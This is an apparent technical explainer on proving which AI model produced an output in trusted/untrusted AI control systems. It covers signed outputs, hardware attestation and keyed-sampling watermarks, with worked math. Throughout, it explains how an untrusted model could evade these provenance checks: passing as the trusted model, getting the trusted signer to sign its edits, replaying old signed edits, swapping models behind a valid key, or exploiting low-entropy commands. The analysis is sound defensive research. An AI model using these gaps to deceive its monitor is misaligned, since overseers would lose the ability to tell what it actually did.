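# Proving which AI model produced an output: signatures, keyed sampling and fingerprints in AI control

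## What a monitor would want to verify about an output's origin

Model provenance is evidence about which AI model produced a particular text, piece of code or command. It comes up in AI control, a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to get useful work out of a model without assuming it will behave well. Some control systems combine a trusted model, which the operators judge unlikely to act against them, with an untrusted model, which is usually more capable but may not behave well. One model proposes an action, the other reviews or edits it, and a monitor (a program, a model or a person) decides whether the result may take effect.

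Suppose a company uses a trusted and an untrusted model on its code, and the monitor receives an edit to the payment module labeled as the trusted model's work. A light check may be enough if the label is right, but it would be a mistake if the untrusted model wrote the edit.

Labels of this sort often come with no proof. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of a popular AI code editor, lets a tool record that a given model wrote, for example, lines 42 to 67 of a file. The record has a field for the model's name but none for a signature, and any compliant tool can write one. This is adequate for bookkeeping but gives a monitor very little evidence of the code's origin. Labels can also be wrong by accident. In spring 2026, Microsoft's editor VS Code began adding the line "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to developers' commit messages, and heise online's *WTF* relayed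 complaints from several users that the line appeared on work they had done without Copilot. Microsoft has since reversed the change, according to TechRadar.

If one program calls both models and keeps their outputs apart, its own records are enough to show which model wrote each output. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent built this way. Its routing code never passes the stronger model's text to a tool, so the smaller, trusted model writes every command that runs, as long as the code has no bugs. Cryptography and statistics become useful once an output has left that program, for instance through a shared repository, another company's server or a log that other processes can edit.

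### Tokens, keys and error rates

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the highest-scoring token, and high ones spread it more evenly. With two tokens that score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one gets 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2.

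Sampling means choosing one token according to these probabilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method. The software draws a number between 0 and 1, then goes down the list of tokens, adding up their probabilities until the total exceeds that number. If "return" has probability 0.6, "raise" 0.3 and "pass" 0.1, a draw of 0.72 picks "raise". A seed fixes the whole sequence of draws, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same text, although in practice small arithmetic differences between machines can change it.

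Entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measures in bits how uncertain the next token is, where p_i is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give one bit, while a 99-to-1 split gives about 0.08. Keyed sampling replaces the ordinary random draws with draws derived from a secret key, which leaves a watermark, a statistical pattern that the key holder can detect. When entropy is close to zero, the next token is almost certain, so the key has almost no effect on which token is chosen.

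The cryptographic tools do not depend on entropy. A hash is a short, fixed-length digest of a message, and with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a second message with the same digest. The sample records in *Agent Trace* use MurmurHash3, a fast hash without that protection. Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone gives no information about authorship. A digital signature adds that information. It is a tag made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A message authentication code uses a single secret key to both make and check tags, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one.

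A test of origin has a false-positive rate, the share of outputs from other sources that it accepts as the trusted model's, and a false-negative rate, the share of the trusted model's outputs that it rejects. In the payment case, a false negative leads to an extra review, while a false positive lets through an untrusted edit as if the trusted model had written it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor that checks 10,000 edits from the untrusted model will accept about 100 of them as trusted, assuming the untrusted model is not trying to pass the test.

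### Four meanings of "it came from the trusted model"

The label on the edit could stand for any of these claims:

1. The holder of the trusted model's key issued these exact bytes.
2. The trusted model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, computed this text.
3. The text is the trusted model's own sampled answer to the recorded prompt.
4. The content is safe.

Signatures and message authentication codes let a monitor check whether the holder of a particular key issued an output. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signed statement that ties a request to its response. Guan notes that the signature does not establish which weights ran, whether somebody added a hidden prompt, or whether the answer is true. If the issuer is dishonest, the signature shows only that the issuer signed the statement.

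A more basic difficulty is that models do not normally sign anything. The software around the model holds the key, and the key stays valid if somebody changes the model behind it. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated such a swap among agents from different organisations. Without a check on the running model, the swap succeeded every time, because the agent's key and certificate had not changed. Adding a check that compared the running model with the approved one stopped it every time. This check ran inside the simulation's own process, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who controls the machine. The simulation does show that verifying an agent's key is separate from verifying which model is running.

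The holder of a key can also be untrustworthy. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, attached a message authentication code to each approval in a chain of four agents. Against an attacker who held the secret key, the code alone did no better than no check. A separate policy on permitted actions contained the attack.

To learn which weights computed a text, a monitor must either be able to rerun the computation or have an attestation, which is a signed statement about what software, model or hardware handled the request. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes attestation as a trusted computer certifying that Output = Program(Input). The certificate also covers the third claim if the program includes the sampling step and its seed and the input is the full prompt, but not if the program only scores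 tokens.

If the trusted model is given a finished edit by another author, it will assign a probability to every token in it. The trusted weights performed that computation, but the trusted model generated none of the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) objects that matching a model's internal values against a stored record is "a proof of reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". Its own method repeats the sampling with the same seed and compares the resulting tokens. Keyed sampling is also relevant to the third claim, because it adds the mark as the tokens are chosen.

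A model can sample a text without being its author. In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) start from an idealised ledger, an append-only log of every prompt and response, and ask which strings in it a provider could fairly call its own. Appearing in the log is not enough, because a model told to copy a page of *The Hobbit* will output Tolkien's words. Song and Shahabi therefore require that a string fixed before the log began should almost never count as the model's, whatever prompts people try. As a result, highly predictable strings are attributed to nobody. In the payment case, a trusted model that repeats an edit from its prompt has still sampled every token of it, so the monitor needs the recorded prompt as well as the answer.

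None of these tools establishes that the content is safe. Wang and colleagues call a model "trusted" if it tries to follow the user, even though it may make mistakes. In their tests the trusted model wrote every command that ran, and 10 of 96 runs still included an action the user had not authorised. Signatures do not establish that a claim is true either. *PCM* (2026) gives the example of one agent asking another to refund $120 on an order. A signature proves who sent the request, but not that the sender's account of what happened is true. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working check on protected actions let through a false claim that compromised signers had validly signed.

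### A short command, a code edit and a prose message

A signature works equally well on four words or forty pages, but tests that look for evidence in the text itself are weaker on short outputs. Suppose a command has two equally likely forms. Another source with the same habits will produce the same form half the time, so a test that looks only at the text and accepts all the trusted model's commands must wrongly accept half of the other source's. To reach a false-positive rate of 1%, the command would need at least a hundred equally likely forms, or about 6.6 bits of entropy. A command like "git push origin main" has far less, because any competent model would write it the same way.

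*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) tested watermarks on outputs of 4 to 20 tokens and describes short text as inherently harder to mark than long text. Recomputation has a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues pool their scores over many tokens because a single token seldom carries enough signal. This is a problem for a monitor because a short command can delete a database. For commands, a signature or the system's own routing records seem to be the only serious options for verifying origin.

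A code edit is longer, but the grammar of the programming language makes many of its tokens predictable. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) tested a small coding model and found consistently more entropy in the tokens that carry a program's content than in its structural ones. Even so, the content tokens may leave little entropy for a watermark to use. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) examined SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark, with the false-positive rate held at 1%. Detection improved with length for prose but stayed near chance for code at every length the samples reached. Few of the code samples were long, and on one of the models tested, fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

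Edits also make an output's origin harder to verify. A formatting tool that changes one space breaks a signature over the exact bytes, even though the program behaves the same. And if the trusted model corrects three lines in a function the untrusted model wrote, naming either model as the sole author is wrong for part of the function. *Agent Trace* has a "mixed" category, but only for work shared between a person and an AI. For work by two models, it relies on labeling each range of lines separately.

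Statistical methods work best on prose messages, which have plenty of tokens and many acceptable ways to say the same thing. However, this flexibility also lets a later writer reword a message without changing its meaning. A monitor probably also has the most time to check prose, since a message usually has to persuade a reader before anything happens, whereas a command takes effect when it runs.

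### The settings behind the evidence

Almost everything known about these tools comes from three related fields, each with an adversary that differs from an untrusted model inside the system.

Research on text provenance has mostly tried to distinguish AI writing from human writing. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) notes that earlier definitions suit that purpose and assume an honest human author. Song and Shahabi point out that the usual guarantee against false positives covers only text produced independently of the watermark key. They think this is too narrow even for ordinary users, who see marked text all the time. It is even less suited to a two-model system, where the untrusted model may routinely read the trusted model's marked output as part of its job. Watermarks also can't identify individual users or agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026)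 observes that a watermark can at best show which model produced a text, not which account was behind it. A monitor therefore couldn't use the watermark to distinguish two agents running on the same marked model.

Audits of model providers try to catch companies that sell one model and run another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) considers a provider that substitutes a model that is cheaper, numerically compressed or stripped of its safety training. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, in which about 46% of the endpoints examined failed a check of the model's identity. An operator who runs both models in-house has an easier task than such an auditor, because the operator has the weights, prompts and seeds. But the auditor's tools only check whether the claimed model produced the output. Rinberg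 and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the server, and state that their scheme offers no defence if the model leaks its own weights as intended behaviour. Similarly, an untrusted model that writes a harmful edit through normal sampling would pass a recomputation check, because it did produce that edit.

Agent security has the architecture closest to that of AI control, but its attacker is generally an outsider who plants text, steals a credential or takes over an agent. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication, and that an agent's identity often rests on conversational context and a description of its role. In the memory-poisoning test by Safin and colleagues, the compromised agent was a scripted routine that never called a language model.

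As of early December 2026, no public experiment appears to have tested whether signatures, watermarks, recomputation or fingerprints can distinguish a trusted model from an untrusted one that is trying to pass as it. The closest is *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which gave each agent in a group its own key that slightly shifted the agent's token probabilities. An auditor with the list of keys then received only the combined text, without names or boundaries, and had to work out which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The best method without watermarks reached 73 to 77%, and two language models that only read the text stayed below 33%.

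Those are good results for reconstructing a conversation after the fact. An error on roughly one token in six or seven is a bigger problem for a monitor that must judge one edit before it takes effect, although pooling evidence over a long edit should help. The larger limitation is that Nian and colleagues assume agents apply their own keys honestly, and exclude deliberate forgery and suppression of the marks from their scope. Wang and colleagues, whose pair of models most resembles the payment case, also tested only cooperative models, and leave open whether their design would work if the planner tried to mislead it.

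## Signed outputs: what the published specifications guarantee

Several engineers and industry groups have published designs for signing a model's outputs. The designs all follow much the same basic procedure, which the edit to the payment module illustrates.

### One edit, from signing to checking

When the trusted model finishes its edit, the software that runs the model computes the edit's SHA-256 digest. It puts this digest in a record with the model's name, the time and a digest of the prompt, then signs the record with its private key. The monitor receives the edit, the record and the signature. It computes the digest of the edit it received, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature with the public key. If the digests match and the signature is valid, the holder of the private key signed a record about exactly these bytes.

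Suppose an attacker alters the edit in transit, changing a refund limit from 500 to 900. This changes only one byte of the edit but about half the bits of its digest, so the comparison fails. The attacker could write the new digest into the record, but then the signature would no longer match the record. From the failure alone, the monitor can tell that something changed but not what.

A formatting tool's harmless changes cause the same failure. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a signature for AI providers' responses and forbids recipients to tidy whitespace before checking it, because two programs could tidy the same text differently and disagree about whether a valid signature is valid. Guan's AEX allows slightly more variation. It first converts the response to a standard form of JSON, a common format for structured data, so spacing between fields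 doesn't matter. But the code is inside one of those fields, where every space counts, so a reformatted edit still fails the check. The simplest remedy is to run the formatter before signing.

An old signed message that is sent again is harder to catch because nothing in it has changed. Suppose the trusted model once wrote an edit that switched off a fraud check for a test, and months later another process submits the same edit with the same signature. The edit passes every check described so far. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) adds two checks: the recipient rejects any signature whose timestamp is more than about 300 seconds from the current time, and any message whose nonce (a value meant to be used only once) it has seen before.

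Flores has the client choose the random value, and the provider copies it into the signed record. A client that receives an old response can then detect that the value doesn't match the one it sent. This protects only the client that made the request. Anyone else who reads the response can tell that the provider served it in some exchange, but not that it belongs to the current one. A monitor that reads edits from a shared repository has the same problem, unless it keeps its own list of requests awaiting answers.

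### AEX: signing the request and the response together

AEX (March 2026) is for hosted-model APIs. It adds one field to each response, containing the signature and the details needed to check it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The signer, which Guan calls the issuer, can be the model's provider, a gateway between the provider and the client, or a program in secure hardware.

The client chooses how much of its request the signature covers, because gateways often have good reasons to add fields such as tracking numbers. The signature can cover the whole request, everything except certain named fields, or only the named fields. With the last option, it also records which named fields were missing. For instance, if the client names the tools field, a gateway can't add tools to a request that had none without detection. The signature also covers the complete response, including any tool calls,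 which usually contain an agent's commands.

Many models send their output in chunks as they write it, and a separate signature on each chunk would not reveal that one had gone missing. AEX links the chunks in a chain instead. Leaving out some fixed labels, the calculation is:

chain_0 = SHA-256(r ‖ e)

chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i−1) ‖ H_i)

Here ‖ means joining two values end to end, r is the digest of the client's request, e is the digest of the request as the service finally ran it, and H_i is the digest of chunk i together with its position. The issuer signs the last value in the chain, which depends on the content, order and number of all the chunks.

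The issuer can also sign checkpoints, so that a client whose connection drops can still verify which part of the output is genuine. A monitor should probably not act on a checkpoint, because the signed part may end mid-command. For example, "rm -rf /tmp/build" deletes one folder, but it begins with "rm -rf /", which tries to delete everything.

Guan also allows intermediaries to change requests and outputs openly. A gateway that rewrites a request signs a receipt containing the digests of the request before and after the change. The receipts must form a chain from the request the client sent to the one the service ran. Outputs work the same way. The source signs its original output, and each program that rewrites it signs a receipt for its own step. Guan does not allow checkpoints for rewritten outputs, because part of a rewritten output may not match any part of the original.

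These output receipts are the part of AEX closest to the case where a trusted model corrects an untrusted model's edit, although Guan's examples are gateways that remove sensitive text or repackage a response. The receipts would show that one party produced a text and another changed it, but not which lines changed, because the client may never see the original. Guan also doesn't claim that a rewrite was correct or reasonable.

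AEX does not try to show which weights or hardware produced a response. For that evidence, Guan suggests combining it with hardware attestation or tests of the model's behaviour. Guan's prototype passed all 60 of its automated tests, which included tampered and cut-off responses. In 100 timed runs, the median time to check a response was between about 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the type of response. The tests and timed runs used one machine and a simple simulator in place of a language model, so they show that the checks can be built and run quickly, but provide little evidence of how the checks would hold up against a determined attacker.

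### Drafts, manifests and signed model files

Sharif goes further than Guan by putting a digest of the model's weights in every signed output. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing unless the IETF takes it up. This one is dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October, apparently without a new version.

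Sharif proposes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any compressed version of the weights, the deployment and each output. Each record contains a digest of the one before it. The deployment record ties the key that signs outputs to a particular set of weights and has a place for a hardware attestation.

The digest of the weights shows which weights ran only if the provider is honest, because the provider's own software fills it in. Sharif's nine-step procedure for checking the full chain compares signatures and digests but does not check the hardware attestation, so a provider that loaded other weights and reported the approved digest would pass.

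Flores, whose August 2026 proposal is also an individual IETF draft, accepts that a provider can sign a false model name and still produce a valid signature. The customer then has lasting evidence of the false claim, which could help in a dispute. This evidence may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it is much less clear that it would deter an untrusted model.

Two of Flores's rules would still be useful to a monitor. A provider can commit publicly to signing everything, so that a missing signature counts as a failure. Otherwise an attacker could remove the signature and have the response treated as ordinary unsigned text. The recipient must look up the key of the provider it meant to ask, rather than trust the key named in the response. A monitor that broke this rule could accept an edit signed with the untrusted model's key, because the signature would be valid for that key.

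The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a more established format, which some AI providers use to label generated media. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that a manifest combines statements about a file with a signature, and that trust in the manifest depends on the signer's identity. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* allows the manifest for a model's output to include the prompt and a link to the model's own manifest. This covers most of what a monitor would want to know about a single model's work, but C2PA has not yet provided guidance for several models working together.

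AEX describes one request and its response, while C2PA manifests can follow a file through later changes, though the history may have gaps. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that somebody may modify a file without updating its provenance, and that a later signer can then add a new manifest. People can still trust the file if they trust that signer. This makes sense when a newspaper vouches for a photograph, but in a code repository the latest signature could cover an earlier edit whose author nobody recorded.

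Model signing protects the model's files rather than its outputs. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes the method. The producer computes a digest for each file in the model, such as its weights, settings and tokenizer, and signs the whole list. The user computes the digests again, ideally just before loading the model into memory, and rejects the model if any differ.

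This would let an operator confirm that the files on disk are the approved trusted model. It would catch a swap made before loading but not one made afterwards, and it gives the monitor nothing to check on the edit itself.

### Hardware attestation and the model that answers

Hardware attestation is meant to link the approved files to the running system. It uses an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware computes digests of the software loaded into the enclave and signs them with a key that traces back to the chip maker or cloud company. Anyone who trusts that company can check what software the enclave started with.

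Phala's *Confidential AI API*, a commercial service, creates a signing key inside the enclave at startup. The attestation includes the matching public key, and the service signs every result with the private key, so a customer can check that a result came from the attested enclave.

*Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) objects to relying on attestation because much of an AI server runs outside the enclave. Even if outsiders can verify that a particular model is running in the enclave, they can't verify that the server uses it to answer requests. A dishonest operator could keep the approved model in the enclave for inspectors and answer customers with a cheaper one. The paper is about a network in which strangers run the models, so this was a realistic worry.

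No paper seems to answer them directly, but other designs deal with part of the problem. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) have the client and the enclave agree on a shared secret, and only the enclave can decrypt the client's messages. A substitute model elsewhere on the server therefore can't read or answer the question. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* presents a working prototype of this kind of connection and reports that running a model in the enclave without special optimisation made it 1.87 times slower.

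*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), another individual IETF draft, adds a signed receipt for each answer. The enclave creates the signing key, and the hardware's attestation covers the public half. Each receipt contains digests of the request, the response and the model files. A model that the operator runs outside the enclave has no access to the key and can't produce a valid receipt.

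This moves the problem inside the enclave, where software writes the receipts. Tsyrulnikov says that the digests do not prove that the response is the model's output for that request. An enclave with two models could sign the output of one under the name of the other. To rule this out, somebody has to inspect the attested software and confirm that it loads the approved weights and sends every request to them. Once that is confirmed, and if the hardware is secure, the objection from Yuan and colleagues mostly no longer applies.

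These designs also have practical gaps. In Tsyrulnikov's design, the attestation is usually made when the software starts, not when the model answers. It also covers only the main processor, whereas large models usually run on GPUs. Customers have to check the proofs themselves, and Phala notes that ordinary web clients don't verify its attestations or receipts.

A company that runs both models on its own servers may not need all this. It would be worth the trouble if the untrusted model might gain control of the machine that runs the trusted one, since an enclave is meant to withstand that.

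### Signing at the serving layer

Most of these designs are for customers who can't see inside a provider's systems. But an organisation that runs both models already has a record of which model it called, because its own serving software sends prompts to each model and collects the tokens. The software can sign each output when it collects the tokens, using a different key for each model.

The blogger meawoppl argued for signing model outputs in March 2026. AI labs control the servers their models run on, so they could sign every response with the same kinds of certificates that already secure websites, using a separate certificate for each model. According to meawoppl, no major lab offered this at the time, because customers could pass signed answers on to others and the lab would be paid only once. The post gives no evidence for that motive, which wouldn't apply to a company signing outputs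 for its own monitor.

For the payment edit, this seems to be the best option unless the monitor can read the serving software's records. IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) is likewise meant for cases where the operator's own log is not enough evidence.

But the serving software will sign whatever the trusted model writes, including text that the untrusted model put in its prompt. Sharif lists a related risk, that anyone with access to a model can get signed outputs for inputs they choose. Sharif suggests limiting the number of requests and including a digest of the prompt in the signature. The digest also lets a monitor confirm that it has the right prompt when it checks for a repeated edit.

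Copying text also doesn't copy its signature. If a developer pastes one function from a signed edit into another file, the signature no longer applies, because it covers the whole edit. The monitor then has no proof of the function's origin and can't attribute it to the untrusted model, since a person or the trusted model could also have written it.

C2PA has tried to keep its manifests attached to text. *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes a method that encodes the manifest as invisible Unicode characters in the text itself. According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, these characters survive copying and pasting. The library also supports manifests in comment blocks, which suit source code better. Neither method helps much when someone copies a single function out of a file, because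 the comment block stays in the old file and a manifest for the whole file doesn't match a part of it. Anyone who wants to hide where a text came from can also delete the invisible characters. Some watermarks instead encode a signature in the choice of words.

### Who can use the key

All of these designs depend on who can use the signing key. CoSAI's wording reflects this by ending each claim with "as attested by identity A". If an attacker can sign as A, the signature still verifies, but the claim can't be trusted.

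This happened on a large scale in May 2026, when attackers published malicious versions of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The attack began with 84 package files across 42 packages and spread to more than 170 others. The attackers had taken over a legitimate release process, so the malicious packages had valid signed statements about their origin. The security firm StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said that such statements confirm which process built a package but not whether that process was behaving as intended.

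SANS Internet Storm Center called this the first documented npm attack to ship malware with valid provenance at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used framework for securing software builds. SLSA (2026) agrees that the signatures were valid and impossible to tell from real ones, but says the build system did not meet Level 3's isolation rules. Those rules matter for a company with an untrusted coding model because the model may run in the same build systems, close to the credentials that sign the results.

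The specifications limit the damage in several ways. Sharif uses three levels of keys. The provider keeps its main key in dedicated security hardware for years, while the keys that sign outputs last only days or weeks. A stolen output key is therefore useful only for a short time, but anyone who obtained the main key could forge the entire chain. Tsyrulnikov requires the enclave to use its signing key only for receipts, so that nobody can pass off a signature made for another purpose as a receipt.

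Key theft also invalidates genuine signatures. When a provider retires a key normally, Flores keeps older signatures valid. If someone may have stolen the key, every signature made with it fails, whatever its date, because a thief can write any date into the record. A monitor that discovered such a theft would lose proof of origin for every edit the trusted model had signed with that key.

Secure hardware can stop an attacker from copying a key, but any program with permission to request signatures can still use the key. The same is true of keys that authenticate prompts. If the untrusted model can get the trusted model's signing service to sign an edit, the monitor will see a valid signature even though nobody stole the key.

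## Keyed sampling: how a secret key leaves a mark in text

When a developer copies one function out of a signed edit, the signature no longer applies to that function. A watermark made by keyed sampling is part of the wording, so it is copied along with the text. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, devised the best-known scheme in autumn 2022 while working at OpenAI. His *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* outlined the scheme and mentioned a working prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner. Aaronson never published a paper on it, but he explained the full rule on the podcast AXRP in 2023.

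### Choosing tokens with a key

Suppose the software that samples the trusted model's tokens holds a secret key. At each step it does the following:

1. It feeds the key, the last few tokens and each candidate token i into a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. This gives every candidate a number r_i between 0 and 1.
2. It takes the model's probability p_i for each candidate and computes r_i^(1/p_i).
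3. It writes the token with the largest result.

For example, the next token in the payment edit might be "return", "raise" or "pass":

| Token | Probability p | Number r from the key | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| raise | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| pass | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

The software writes "raise". "Pass" has a higher r than "return" but scores far lower, because its probability is small, so its r is raised to a large power. An improbable word is chosen only if its r is very close to 1.

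After other preceding tokens the numbers would be different, and "return" would win 60% of the time. To see why, write s_i for r_i^(1/p_i). To someone without the key, r_i looks like a uniform random number, so the chance that s_i is below some value x is x^(p_i). Token i wins with the value x if all the other results are below x. The chance of that is x^(1 − p_i), since the other probabilities add up to 1 − p_i. The density of s_i at x is p_i x^(p_i − 1), so

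P(token i wins) = ∫₀¹ p_i x^(p_i − 1) · x^(1 − p_i) dx = ∫₀¹ p_i dx = p_i

Researchers call a watermark with this property distortion-free. Such a watermark is attractive for a trusted model because the operators judged the model on its ordinary behaviour and would not want the watermark to change that behaviour.

The guarantee covers one token at a time. If the same few tokens come up again, the key gives the same numbers, so the choices in a repetitive text are no longer independent. One remedy is to use the key only the first time a sequence appears and sample normally when it repeats.

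### What the detector adds up

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model. It recomputes r for each token from the key and the tokens before it, then adds up −ln(1 − r) across all tokens. The token "raise" above contributes −ln(0.2), or about 1.61.

In unmarked text r is a uniform random number, so −ln(1 − r) has an average of 1 and a variance of 1. Marked text scores higher because the software favoured tokens with a high r. If two tokens are equally likely, the software simply picks the one with the larger r. The larger of two uniform numbers has density 2r, and the average score is

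∫₀¹ −ln(1 − r) · 2r dr = 1.5

Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step of a 100-token edit. The marked edit scores about 150. Unmarked text of the same length scores about 100 with a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so the marked edit is 5 standard deviations above the unmarked average. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would miss about 1% of such edits.

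Over 10 tokens, marked text scores about 15 and unmarked text about 10. The standard deviation is now about 3.2, so the difference is only 1.6 standard deviations. At the same false-positive rate, the detector would recognise roughly one marked text in seven.

If only one token is possible, the software writes it regardless of its r. The score then averages 1, as in unmarked text, so there is no signal at any length. On AXRP, Aaronson gives the example of asking a model for the first 200 prime numbers, where the key could affect little except the spacing.

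Most real tokens are somewhere in between. With a 99-to-1 split, the average score is about 1.05, and the text would need about 10,700 tokens to reach 5 standard deviations. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows with 1/H², where H is the average entropy per token, so halving the entropy makes the required text about four times as long. The length grows much more slowly as the required confidence rises.

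Temperature matters for the same reason. For two tokens that score 2 and 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 0.84 bits to 0.53. At temperature 0 the model always writes its top token, so a company that runs its coding model this way can't watermark the output by keyed sampling.

A monitor that accepted only marked text would therefore send nearly every short command for extra review, including the trusted model's own. This is safe but makes the watermark pointless for commands. Lowering the threshold would let through more of the trusted model's commands, but also more of the untrusted model's.

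For longer text, a formula predicts the detector's false-positive rate. Meta's TextSeal uses a version of Aaronson's scheme. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) checked the system's formula on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the measured rate never exceeded the predicted one. But like the usual guarantees against false positives, the formula does not cover an untrusted model that has read marked text.

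The detector also works after small changes to the text. Aaronson's version scored sequences of five tokens, so changing one token affects only its score and those of the next four. A formatting tool that makes a few changes would break a signature but may leave most of the watermark in place.

### Green lists

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) leave the sampling random and change the probabilities instead. At each step, a hash of the previous token splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before turning the scores into probabilities. Marked text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

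The detector counts them. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and G of the T tokens in a text are green, it computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the count expected in unmarked text. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so an unmarked passage of 36 tokens should have contained about 9 green ones. The marked passage had 28, which gives a z of about 7.3. They suggest a threshold of z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages should exceed. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, they detected 98.4% of marked 200-token passages at this threshold.

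The method is simple and works well on prose, but it changes what the model writes. Suppose the right token in a line of code has probability 0.99 and is red, while the alternative is green. With δ = 2, the probability of the right token falls to 0.93, so the model picks the wrong one 7% of the time instead of 1%. In prose the wrong token might be an odd word, but in the payment module it could be a bug. Under a stricter version of the method, which never allows red tokens, the model could not write the right token at all.

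Low entropy also weakens the signal, because the model usually picks a near-certain token whether it is red or green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop that adds up an array, which nobody can attribute because people and models write it the same way.

In theory, distortion-free schemes avoid the change in probabilities. In 6,000 comparisons in five languages, human raters showed no overall preference between answers with and without TextSeal's watermark. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, accuracy was 93.3% with the watermark and 97.0% without it. The extra failures came from leaving out an import line. Sander and colleagues think the benchmark differences are within the normal variation between seeds and keys, but the HumanEval gap was the same size at both temperatures they tried. A company watermarking a coding model should probably measure the effect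 on accuracy itself.

### Tournaments and second keys

Aaronson's scheme always gives the same answer for the same prompt and key. This is awkward for a chatbot and for a control system that samples several attempts at a task and compares them. Later schemes add some ordinary randomness, which weakens the watermark.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google has released as open source, uses a tournament to choose each token. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) describes the tournament as a binary tree. The bottom row contains tokens drawn at random from the model's probabilities, often with repeats. The tokens compete in pairs. In each round, the key and the preceding text give each token a new 0 or 1, and the higher number wins, with ties broken at random. The software adds the overall winner to the text.

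If a round has two equally likely tokens, and the key gives "return" a 1 and "raise" a 0, "return" wins unless both competitors are "raise", so its chance rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Another key could reverse the numbers, and on average over all keys each token still appears half the time. The detector measures how often the tokens in a text have a 1. After one round, this is 62.5% in marked text and 50% in unmarked text. More rounds add evidence, and SynthID-Text can use 30. The software can calculate how each round changes the probabilities instead of drawing a billion tokens.

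TextSeal, published in May 2026, picks one of two secret keys at random at each step and applies Aaronson's rule with it. The detector has no record of which key produced which token, so it scores the text under both and averages the scores.

This weakens the signal. If the keys are used equally and there are two equally likely choices, the right key gives an average score of 1.5 and the wrong one gives 1, for a combined average of 1.25. This halves the excess over unmarked text, while averaging the two scores reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. Over 100 tokens, the signal in the earlier example therefore falls from 5 standard deviations to 3.5. TextSeal's default setting uses the second key for only one token in ten, which keeps the figure at about 4.5 but makes the answers less varied.

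*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, October 2026), from the same group at Meta, avoids most of this loss. It merges the numbers from both keys into one and adds fresh random noise, so the detector can score the merged number at every token. With equally varied answers and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, TextSeal2 detected 8 to 22 percentage points more of the 100-token answers than TextSeal did. With a refinement that gives less weight to predictable tokens, it detected 78% of 100-token answers and 97% of 200-token answers from one model.

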